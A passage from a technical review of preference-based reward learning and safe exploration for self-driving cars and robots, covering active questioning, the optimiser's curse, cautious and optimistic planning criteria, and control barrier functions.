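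Fifteen people then answered 15 questions from each rule in the driving simulator. They found the information-gain questions easier and preferred the drive that the resulting reward produced. This is encouraging, but the study only compared the two learned rewards with each other and didn't test whether either was good enough for a real car. Participants also began by ranking the features by importance to make their answers more consistent, which passengers in a real car wouldn't normally do.

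Other studies used similar numbers of questions. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), where the program chooses several questions at a time to save computation, compares methods after 30 answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines comparisons with demonstrations. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the demonstrations should come first so that the program can use them to choose its questions.

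All these methods learn the weights of a linear reward. If such a reward increases with speed, the highest possible speed is best, so it can't represent someone who prefers 110 km/h to both 90 and 130 unless the designer adds a feature for that preference. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, therefore modelled the reward as a Gaussian process over the features. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they fixed the reward at zero for one arbitrary point. Because people's answers are choices rather than numerical measurements of the reward, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, and they approximated it by a Gaussian centred on the most probable reward function.

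In the driving simulator, the features were speed, heading, distance to the other car and distance to the nearest lane centre. With up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process predicted people's simulated choices better than a linear model when the true reward was nonlinear, and caught up with the linear model when the true reward was linear. Learning was much faster when questions were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random.

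Finding the best drive takes less information than learning the whole reward. In a second version, one of the two drives in each question was always the one the program currently rated highest. This version had the lowest regret at first, but the original did better in the long run, probably because the second version sometimes left out drives whose reward it had underestimated. The original took 83 seconds to choose each question from a stored set of 1,000 trajectories, or more than four and a half hours for 200 questions, while the second version took 0.12 seconds per question.

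The test with real people used a robot playing mini-golf. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's choices, compared with 62% for a linear reward. Only ten people took part, with five test questions each, and the best mini-golf shot often lies in the middle of the range, which a linear reward can't represent. So the study supports using curved rewards but doesn't establish how many questions it takes to learn a driving reward.

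### Asking during the drive

A program that learns the whole reward may ask about situations that never come up. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead let the car ask while it is driving, and only when the answer is likely to improve its next decision. The value of a question is

the expected reward of the best action after the answer − the expected reward of the best action now

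Suppose the car has to choose between 130 km/h with a 1-second gap and 100 km/h with a 3-second gap. The speed reward gives these 7 and 3 points, and the gap reward gives them 6 and 9. With equal beliefs, the faster option has the higher expected reward, 6.5. If the car first asks the passenger which they prefer, the expected reward of its choice rises to 7.9, so the question is worth 1.4 points. If the car were already 99% sure of the gap reward, neither answer would change its decision and the question would be worth nothing. (The formula printed in the paper finds the best action separately for each possible reward before averaging, which would make every question worth zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

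The car asks only if the best question is worth more than a set threshold. In a simulated motorway study with 22 people, this method used 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a method that asked whenever it was uncertain and 8.8 for one that asked at random times. The car's average speed differed from what people had asked for by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% and 11.3% for the other two methods. The uncertainty-based method was a weak baseline, though, since about 8.5 of its 10.3 questions repeated the one before. Myers and colleagues assume that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge is difficult in city traffic. If a driver has to think about a question, the answer may come too late to be useful.

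### What a posterior over rewards leaves out

A posterior divides probability among the rewards the designer included, so the probabilities add up to one even if all of those rewards are wrong.

Suppose the passenger in the example really cares about smooth braking, which neither candidate reward includes, and drives with longer gaps happen to be smoother. After ten independent answers in favour of drive B, the odds are about 140,000 to 1 for the gap reward. The car now assigns almost all the probability to the wrong reward, and it may brake harshly whenever that preserves the gap. More answers to the same question would make this worse. Knox and colleagues note that a neural network could avoid choosing features in advance, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that such networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons.

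Disagreement between people causes a different error, because the Bradley–Terry model treats every answer as a noisy report of one shared reward. Suppose ten people compare drives A and B, and five choose each. The even split suggests that people differ, but with only two candidate rewards, the posterior gives the speed reward a probability of 96%. This happens because the speed reward predicts less decisive answers to this question, not because most people want speed. Myers and colleagues, like Bıyık and colleagues in 2019, encouraged participants to answer consistently, so their results provide little evidence about how well the methods work with a mixed group of annotators.

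The data also don't cover every situation. Bıyık (2021) gives the example of a car that has learned to match its demonstrations, meets an aggressive driver unlike any it has seen, and has an accident because it keeps matching them. Linear rewards can be badly wrong in such cases without any sign of it. For example, the gap reward falls by 1.5 points when the gap shrinks from 3 seconds to 2.5, and by the same amount when it shrinks from half a second to zero, which is a crash. A Gaussian process would at least have a large standard deviation far from its data.

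A learned reward is also hard to check, because nobody has the true one to compare it with. Knox and colleagues suggest applying the same tests as for hand-written rewards, starting with whether a parked car scores higher than a crash. With a posterior over rewards, an engineer can sample many rewards and see how often they fail the test.

### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving planners use the word "preference" for several kinds of data, and some of it doesn't come from people. The planner in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* first learns to imitate recorded driving and to predict five scores that a simulator calculates by fixed rules. The scores cover collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. It then combines them with a score for resemblance to human driving:

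R = ω₁ log(human likeness) + ω₂ log(no collision) + ω₃ log(drivable area) + ω₄ log((5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12)

Because of the logarithms, the reward drops sharply as the collision score approaches zero, so a comfortable ride can't make up for a collision as it could if the scores were simply added. But the weights, including the 5, 5 and 2, are again set by hand. The "preference" labels also come from this formula: among trajectories that resemble the recorded human driving, those with a reward above −0.6 are labeled desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable. Human opinion enters only through the recordings and the designer's choice of rules.

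DriveDPO trains on pairs of better and worse trajectories, and TrajHF adjusts a planner to human driving preferences. RAD uses reinforcement learning in detailed 3D reconstructions of real scenes.

Safety drivers' interventions also provide comparisons, since a takeover suggests that the driver's correction was better than the car's plan. These comparisons are biased because they cover only the moments when somebody was worried. Cautious safety drivers also take over more often than relaxed ones, so the same plan can get different labels. Knox and colleagues point out that this caution can make a car look worse when measured by distance per takeover and better when measured by distance per collision.

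Few of these systems seem to track how uncertain the reward is. The planner with the logarithmic reward predicts a single number for each trajectory and picks the trajectory with the highest one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on 350 human comparisons for a simulated off-road robot. People also ticked the reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", which gives the network more to learn from than the choices alone. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the share of successful runs from 67.5% to 77.5%.

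Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of whole clips don't determine a unique reward for each step, so they penalise rewards that are large or that change abruptly from one step to the next. The penalty selects one of the many rewards that fit the comparisons, and the robot then trains on that one as if it were exact.

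## What happens when a planner maximises a learned reward

A planner that treats a learned reward as correct scores its candidate manoeuvres and drives the one with the highest score. Some scores are too high and others too low, and a manoeuvre is more likely to come first if its score is too high. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even when the scores as a whole are not. This is called the optimiser's curse. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and proves it for a planner that drives with a learned model of traffic.

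### The optimiser's curse

Let J*(a) be the true value of manoeuvre a, J(a) its estimated value and e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) the error. Call the manoeuvre with the highest estimate â and the truly best one a*. Since the planner picks â, J(â) must be at least as high as J(a*). Writing each estimate as the true value plus the error and rearranging gives

J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*)

The left side is the regret. Its bound depends only on the learned reward's errors at two manoeuvres, the one the planner chose and the one it should have chosen. The learned reward can be badly wrong about thousands of other manoeuvres without adding to the regret, as long as it ranks none of them highest.

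Now suppose that each estimate is unbiased, so its error would average zero if researchers collected new data and learned the reward again many times. The truly best manoeuvre stays the same each time, so e(a*) averages zero. The chosen manoeuvre changes with the data, because a lucky error helps it to win. Averaging both sides leaves

E[e(â)] ≥ expected regret ≥ 0

So the planner overestimates its own choice, by at least the regret that it can expect from that choice.

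If all candidates are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the winner's score is too high on average by 1.54 with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and about 4.9 with a million. Regret is zero in this case because every choice is equally good, but the true reward is lower on average than the winner's score.

The curse does harm when the candidates differ. Suppose a car has one well-tested manoeuvre with a true value of 1 and an exact estimate, and some untested ones with a true value of 0 and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The car drives worse as it considers more untested manoeuvres, because it becomes more likely to choose one of them. It does so 16% of the time when there is one untested manoeuvre, 79% of the time when there are nine, and almost always when there are 99.

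These figures assume independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 and 100 candidates, it falls from 2.51 to 1.25.

Errors that only some candidates share are more dangerous. If the reward overrates every manoeuvre that cuts in close, the planner will keep choosing them, and trying more variations won't average out the error.

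### Searching harder with a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose measured how much this matters on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Hopper had to run, and an arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target.

They trained small neural networks on comparisons of short clips, using the Bradley–Terry model. For the running robots, a crowd of people supplied 2,000 comparisons, which agreed with the true reward on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program that sometimes made mistakes supplied most of the comparisons. Bakshi and Bose also compared several hundred pairs of clips themselves, without seeing the true rewards.

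The planner is of the same kind as the one on the litter-collecting boat. It starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it makes 256 randomly varied copies of that policy's plan for the next 20 steps and adds up the learned reward for each copy. It then averages the copies with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(Jᵢ / λ)

and carries out the first action of the average. A high λ gives all the copies similar weights, which makes for a gentle search. A low λ puts nearly all the weight on the top score. The planner used the simulator's own physics to predict motion, so any damage had to come from the reward or from the planning itself.

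The table gives the true return, which is the total true reward of a run. The last column shows the same planner's return when it had access to the true reward.

| Task and comparisons | Cloned policy | Gentle search, λ = 3 | Hard search, λ = 0.01 | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
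| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In all five rows, searching hard to maximise the learned reward did worse than not planning at all. The learned reward only partly explains the Hopper result, because hard search hurt performance there even with the true reward. The robot tended to fall over later than a 20-step plan could predict. Search helped on the window task, raising the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 comparisons, hard search became safe on the drawer task but still failed on the plate task.

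The fourth row, a loss of 76%, is the strangest. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, even though the person agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide and the network predicted unseen answers with 97% accuracy. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When they ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs made no difference, but the drawer never opened when they left out the 55 undecided pairs instead.

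A planner compares slight variations of one plan, which are the comparisons people find hardest. This may be a drawback of asking people easy questions, as the information-gain rule does, although Bakshi and Bose didn't test that rule.

Accuracy on unseen comparisons is therefore a poor warning sign. One network for the drawer predicted 88% of them correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

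The learned and true rewards diverged in two ways. On the drawer task with the program's answers, the arm moved its hand into a corner that the data didn't cover and stayed there. The learned return rose while the true return fell. On the plate task, and with human answers, the learned return of the completed run fell as well. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimiser's curse at every step, where each plan looked good when the planner chose it but another looked better a moment later. They don't claim to have proved either explanation.

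The problem also arose with a second method, which scored N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and took the best. This is closer to how many driving systems choose from a list of trajectories. With 500 comparisons, the second method did worse than a single noisy action once N reached 16, but with 2,000 it did better at every N. None of the tasks involved driving, and most results come from ten runs, so the size of the loss on a road is unknown.

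### How much search a reward can support

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how far a planner can trust its scores. Scale the weights so that they average 1, and let s be their distance from equal weights:

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the candidates. An error that all candidates share adds nothing to it. Then

true gain ≥ learned gain − σₑ s

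where both gains are relative to a plain average of the candidates. Suppose the scores of 256 candidates are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and σₑ is 0.3.

| Candidates that share the weight | s | Learned gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −2.0 |

Moving from the best 16 plans to the single best adds 0.8 to the learned gain but removes the whole guarantee. This is a worst case, in which the errors happen to raise the scores of exactly the plans that the planner selects. With independent errors, the single best score would be too high by at most about 0.85 on average.

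If σₑ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the planner shouldn't search. Otherwise the best guarantee comes from weights of the form

wᵢ = max(0, (Jᵢ − c) / λ)

with λ set so that λs = σₑ, and c set so that the weights average 1.

Nobody knows σₑ, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. Someone ranks each pair, and the share p that the learned reward orders the same way gives an estimated correlation

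ρ = sin(π(p − ½))

and an error of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the reward gets 80% of the pairs right, ρ is 0.81 and the factor is 0.59. At 50% or below, the planner stops searching.

### Cautious criteria

Another approach is to keep several plausible rewards and distrust a manoeuvre when their values for it differ widely. The rewards can be sampled from a posterior or learned by an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

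Suppose a car is behind a lorry and can overtake if it cuts back in close. It has ten equally likely rewards. Nine give overtaking 10 points, and the tenth, which cares a great deal about the gap, gives it −20. Staying behind gets 6 points from five of the rewards and 4 from the others. With μ as the mean over the ten rewards and σ as their standard deviation, the usual criteria give these scores:

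| Criterion | Formula | Overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | μ | 7 | 5 |
| Worst case | lowest of the ten | −20 | 4 |
| Variance penalty | μ − 0.1σ² | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| Cautious ensemble | μ − σ | −2 | 4 |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of the worst 20% | −5 | 4 |
| Uncertainty discounting | μ / (1 + σ) | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Expected reward favours overtaking, and every cautious criterion favours staying behind.

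*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) applies the worst case and the variance penalty to each cell that a robot might enter in a small grid world. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies a simpler version to the weights of a linear reward. Each type of terrain gets its expected weight if the demonstrations determined it reasonably well, and the lowest allowed weight if they did not. A car could treat ice this way if its designer had considered only dry roads. In simulation, a ground robot using this method avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests.

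Conditional value at risk takes the average over the worst outcomes instead of the single worst. For a chosen level α it is

CVaR(X) = max over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / (1 − α) }

With α = 0.8, the best t for overtaking is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 3/0.2 = −5. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the expected reward:

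score = q E[X] + (1 − q) CVaR(X)

The car in the example would overtake only if q were above 0.82. For problems with a limited number of states, a standard linear program finds the best policy quickly.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two small problems. In one, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing parts, and the cost of leaving them in place was uncertain. With q = 1, the factory never replaced anything, because the expected cost of waiting was low. With q = 0, it always replaced the oldest parts and sometimes the younger ones. Values in between slightly lowered the expected reward but gave much better results in the worst 1% of cases. In the other, a robot had seen one demonstration that kept to white cells, and the policy optimised for the mean reward took a shortcut through red ones.

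The most cautious policy sometimes took a red shortcut too, because the white cells might also be costly. Brown and colleagues' second version avoids this by first subtracting the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under each sampled reward. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary zero point that each reward has when it is learned from comparisons. Without it, two rewards that always lead to the same choices can give the same policy different values.

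Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides instead of subtracting, and counts disagreement between human annotators as well as between networks:

score = μ / (1 + σ_networks + σ_annotators)

(The weights in the general formula are adjustable, and these are the values used in the experiments.) In a grid world with traps that looked rewarding, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. Three programs acted as the annotators, and one of them gave erratic rewards in exactly the trap cells. So the uncertainty was high just where the reward was wrong, which made the test easier than most real cases would be.

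In the smallest grid the true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning. That is what an agent would get for using up all 40 steps without reaching either the trap or the goal. (The paper also reports an observed return of 9.1, about what reaching the goal would give, which is hard to reconcile with −4.0.)

Dividing by uncertainty also makes options with negative rewards look better, because dividing a negative number by a larger one brings it closer to zero. If every reward in the lorry example were 10 points lower, people would make all the same choices, but overtaking would score −3/10 = −0.3 and staying behind −5/2 = −2.5, so a planner using the cautious rule would now overtake.

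### Which remedies helped

Bakshi and Bose tested several remedies on their robots, using learned rewards in every test. The automatic temperature adjusts λ at each step using the planner's weights.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program's answers | Drawer, human answers | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
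| Cautious ensemble, μ − σ | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated from 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer task with the program's answers, but hardly worked in the other cases. Bakshi and Bose suggest that its networks disagree about places outside the data, such as the corner where the arm got stuck, but share the small errors that mislead the planner on the plate task.

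Calibration was the safest method. The arm succeeded in every run, and with human answers the planner correctly did not search. But on all the arm tasks in the table, the robot would have done better with no planner. The calibration also ranked the pairs by their true returns, which a real robot doesn't have.

The biggest improvement on the drawer came when Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 comparisons on runs that the planner had produced with an early version of the reward. Hard search then reached 834 instead of 504, and 975 with the cautious ensemble. That beats the cloned policy, which no method in the table did on the drawer, and it matches the result from 2,000 ordinary comparisons.

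### Seeking out uncertain rewards

If comparisons are most useful where the planner goes wrong, a robot that is still learning has a reason to go there on purpose. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, built a planner that adds a bonus for uncertainty where the cautious methods subtract a penalty. It scores a plan of H steps by

Σ γᵗ (μ_r + λ_r σ_r + λ_d σ_d) + γᴴ (μ_v + λ_v σ_v)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, and γ makes later steps count for less. The first two terms are the predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty about it. The third is a bonus for uncertainty about how the robot will move. The last bracket contains the predicted value, which is the reward expected after the plan ends, and a bonus for uncertainty about it. Ensembles supply the means and the uncertainties, and the program tunes the three λ's as it learns.

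This is the upper-confidence rule applied to whole plans. The robot tries the plan, the program selects clips of the attempt with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, and an annotator compares them. If the predicted reward was too high, the comparisons lower it. Once the comparison budget runs out, the robot switches from this planner to a policy trained on the learned reward without the uncertainty bonus.

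In the lorry example, μ + σ is 16 for overtaking and 6 for staying behind, so the optimistic car overtakes. Suppose a person then watches both manoeuvres and prefers staying behind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this one answer raises the probability of the tenth reward from 10% to about 91%, and the car now stays behind.

Nabail and colleagues prove a regret bound over N episodes that grows like

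H³ √N (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2))

plus the accumulated errors in the value estimates. Γ_d and Γ_r are the maximum information gains about the motion and the reward. Ignoring logarithms, the average regret goes to zero only if both grow more slowly than the cube root of N and the value errors shrink. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes, known limits on the norms and a planner that always finds the best plan. The real system uses neural networks, which give no such assurance.

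It learned quickly. On ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, its success rate averaged 76.1% over a million training steps, compared with 62.6% for the same system without optimism and about 61% for two methods that don't plan. It was well ahead at opening a drawer, with 77.7% against 43.7% without optimism. Both methods without planning did slightly better than it at pressing a coffee machine's button.

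Surprisingly little of this came from the bonus for uncertain rewards:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain motion | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| No optimism at all | 62.6% |

Most versions had only five runs per task, so the top three rows are too close to tell apart. Uncertainty about the reward seems to have helped more in choosing questions than in choosing actions. The annotator was a program that always answered according to the true reward, so these results don't show how well the method works with people who make mistakes or can't decide.

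Bakshi and Bose included a planner modelled on this one in their tests. It performed best with the true reward, but with a learned reward it scored 68 on the plate and never succeeded. Their version had a fixed reward, so nobody corrected the arm when it pursued an overrated plan. The planner also performed badly when they removed the optimism bonus, so optimism was not the only cause. With or without the bonus, it searched well enough to find plans that the learned reward overrated.

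### When optimism is acceptable

Optimism about a reward makes sense when a bad trial does little harm and somebody will correct the reward before the robot acts on it many more times. A simulator meets both conditions. A test track with a safety driver may also meet them if the driver can stop a manoeuvre in time and a person judges it soon afterwards. A car carrying passengers in traffic meets neither, because the first trial may cause an accident and nobody is there to compare clips of the driving and correct the reward.

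Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, let a planner exploit a faulty reward deliberately in order to find the faults. One of their examples is a reward for high average speed on a motorway, which cars could earn by blocking the slip roads so that nobody else can join. The method trains a policy on the current reward and asks people to compare its driving with that of a trusted reference policy. It then learns a correction:

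new reward = original reward + g

If the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the rejected drive rather than raise the score of the preferred one. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, as many hand-written ones do. On a set of benchmarks for this kind of failure, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The answers were again simulated rather than given by people.

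A method can also combine optimism and caution, as SafeOpt does with its upper and lower bounds. A planner could likewise use optimistic estimates of comfort while a separate, cautious rule sets a minimum distance from other cars. This protects people only if the minimum distance isn't derived from the same uncertain reward.

### Where caution fails

A cautious planner can be useless. Brown and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway because it considers only the unlikely bad outcomes. In the lorry example, staying behind is the wrong choice by 4 to 6 points under nine of the ten rewards, but the cautious car stays behind every time it meets a lorry.

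The worst-case rule is especially prone to this, because it has its own version of the optimiser's curse. If the rewards for a manoeuvre are Gaussian, the worst of 10 samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 100 is 2.51 below it. The car therefore becomes more cautious just because its engineers drew more samples. Conditional value at risk converges as the number of samples grows, but a heavy enough penalty on uncertainty also makes the car too cautious. The sampled rewards may differ very little for a parked car, so the planner chooses to park.

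Caution also fails when all the rewards share the same error. If the tenth reward had also left out the gap, overtaking would get 10 points from all ten, and every criterion in the table would favour it. A larger ensemble wouldn't help if its members had all learned from the same comparisons. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, disagreement between the five networks understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

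People can miss the same errors as a reward trained on their answers. When one of the two researchers ranked the 100 calibration pairs for a reward trained on their own answers, the planner relied too heavily on the reward and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer every time. Part of the problem was that both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, so only the easy pairs counted. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10 as well. A second evaluator is still a sensible precaution, but if the clips don't show the motorcyclist behind the lorry, neither evaluator can mark the manoeuvre down.

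## Exploring where a mistake cannot be undone

A car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry 40 metres away. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, it can still stop in time. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3, full braking only slows it to 13 m/s before it hits the lorry. Its present position and speed break no limit on either road, but on the slippery one it can no longer avoid an accident.

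SafeOpt certifies a setting as safe for a whole trial, after which the engineer resets the machine. A car in traffic cannot be reset, so each action starts from the state the last one produced. Before trying anything new, the car has to check which states the action could lead to and what it could still do from them.

### A safe way back

Researchers often study this problem in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and a rule for which state follows each action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended safe search to such processes in 2016, three years before GoOSE. They modelled the unknown safety of each state with a Gaussian process. Their agent may enter a state only if

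1. the state's lower confidence bound is above the safety limit,
2. the agent can get there through states it has already certified, and
3. the agent can get back from there, again through certified states.

In the grid below, a small robot starts at A1 and moves up, down, left or right. The numbers are heights. The robot can drop down a step of 2 but climb only a step of 1, and entering a hazard would wreck it.

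| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | hazard | hazard |
| 3 | 0 | hazard | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve cells are safe to stand on, and an engineer who could lift the robot into any cell could test all nine. On its own, the robot can explore only six. Hazards cut off C3 and D3. The robot also has to avoid B2, because it could drop in from A2 or B1 without damage but could never climb out.

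Before the robot enters B2, it has to find out whether it can climb back out. Suppose it predicts a height of −0.5 for B2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 2, the lower bound is −1.3, so the way back might require a climb of 1.3, which is too much. The robot has to take more measurements from the cells around B2 before it can decide.

In 2020, Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui added an unknown reward to the problem. Their agent first expands the certified region and then looks for the most rewarding behaviour inside it, much as StageOpt does for controller settings.

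### When the outcome of an action is unknown

The 2016 method assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). They call a state safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to a set of states known to be safe, such as hovering for a drone.

The agent relies on limits to how much the outcome can change when the state or the action changes slightly. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within

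L_s × (distance between s and s′) + L_a × (difference between a and a′)

of s″. Each recorded move gives one such region, and the true outcome lies where all the regions overlap.

Suppose a robot on a straight track was commanded to drive 1 metre forward from the 3-metre mark and ended at 4 metres. Positions between 0 and 4.25 metres are known to be safe. Both limits are 1, so changing the starting point or the command by some distance shifts the end point by at most that distance. The same command from 3.2 metres must end between 3.8 and 4.2 metres, so the robot may try it. A command of 1.1 metres from 3.2 metres could end anywhere between 3.7 and 4.3 metres, which extends past the known safe range, so the robot may not try it.

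The algorithm adds a state to the safe set if one of its actions is certain to lead back into the set, and repeats this check until no more states qualify. The agent then chooses the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about all outcomes per move required. Bıyık and colleagues warn that choosing by the expected growth of the safe set instead can work very badly when the motion is continuous.

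They tested the algorithm on two simulated navigation tasks. Their guarantee holds with certainty if the two limits are correct and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Traffic doesn't meet the second condition, because another driver may brake on one occasion and accelerate on the next.

### Sets that a controller can stay inside

Continuous motion requires a control-invariant set. From every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system inside it, and the same is true at every later moment. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, one such set contains all states with

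h = d − v²/(2μg) ≥ 0

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The value of h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. In the example with the lorry it is 17 metres on the dry road and −28 metres on the slippery one.

Engineers can use such a function, called a control barrier function, to filter the actions that another program proposes. The filter changes each action as little as possible while ensuring that

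h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now)

With λ = 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it may approach zero but never becomes negative.

The filter needs to know the dynamics, since μ determines where the set ends. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, learn the unknown part of the dynamics while staying inside the set. They start with a linear approximation that the engineer already has, and a Gaussian process learns what it leaves out. Instead of a stopping distance they use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its target state. A state x belongs to the set if some allowed input satisfies

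(predicted rate of change of V) + βσ(x)‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ −λV(x)

The second term is the most that the model's error could add, so V must fall even in the worst case. As new data lowers σ(x), more states meet this condition.

Over twelve rounds on a simulated system with two variables, the data grew from 100 points to 3,400 and the set grew by 27.7%. The system never broke a limit. The method also kept the levels in three simulated water tanks between 45% and 87%. Without the method, one level fell to 44.8%.

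The guarantee can't explain why the system stayed safe in the early rounds, though. In the first three, the model's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points, so its worst case was much too mild. The controller is also allowed to break the safety condition, at a penalty, when no input satisfies it. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident predictions can make the set too large, and they recommend checking the intervals regularly and widening them if necessary.

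### Exploring with a route to fall back on

A vehicle in a partly unknown place can also explore while keeping a known route. In *Moving Horizon Planning and Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Active Exploration*, Soliman and Findeisen give the vehicle a path to its destination that avoids all unmapped areas and may therefore be long. The vehicle follows this path until its sensors reach an unmapped area or a new obstacle. It then computes an obstacle-free region within its field of view and may leave the path as long as it stays in that region.

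Its controller minimises a weighted sum of the distance from a locally planned path and the uncertainty about the obstacle edge nearest the destination, where the hidden part begins. This is another example of dual control, because a detour can be worth taking if it lets the sensors see around the corner. If exploring stops being worthwhile or the vehicle gets stuck, the vehicle returns along the route it has just explored and rejoins the original path.

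In both simulations, a mobile robot in an office found its new route blocked and had to go back. The results show that the fallback works, but not that exploring saves time.

The method assumes that obstacles stand still, and a car on a one-way street with traffic behind it can't retrace its route. As written, the controller also keeps the planned positions inside the free region but doesn't require that the vehicle be able to stop there. This matters little for a slow robot, but a car with 40 metres of free road in view would have to stay below 27 m/s on the dry road and 15 m/s on the slippery one to be able to stop in that distance.

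### Recognising unfamiliar traffic

In traffic, whether a state has a safe way out also depends on what other drivers will do, and nobody has a formula that predicts this. Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning therefore often use ensembles to detect situations that the training didn't cover.

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten networks to drive a simulated 16-metre lorry on a one-way motorway. Each network estimates the total future reward of every action. The lorry takes the action with the highest average estimate among those whose ten estimates have a standard deviation below 2% of their average. If no action meets this limit, the lorry brakes hard. The researchers chose 2% because the ratio settled at about 1% in familiar traffic.

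They then placed a stationary vehicle on the motorway, although no car in training had a desired speed below 15 m/s. A single network trained in the usual way braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also estimated that keeping the same speed was best, but its disagreement rose above the threshold as soon as the sensors detected the vehicle, so the lorry braked in time. In another test, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision, while the ensemble waited until the car had passed.

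These are a few staged cases, and the check was off during training, when the lorry learned from simulated crashes. Hard braking isn't always a safe fallback either, especially with a car close behind.

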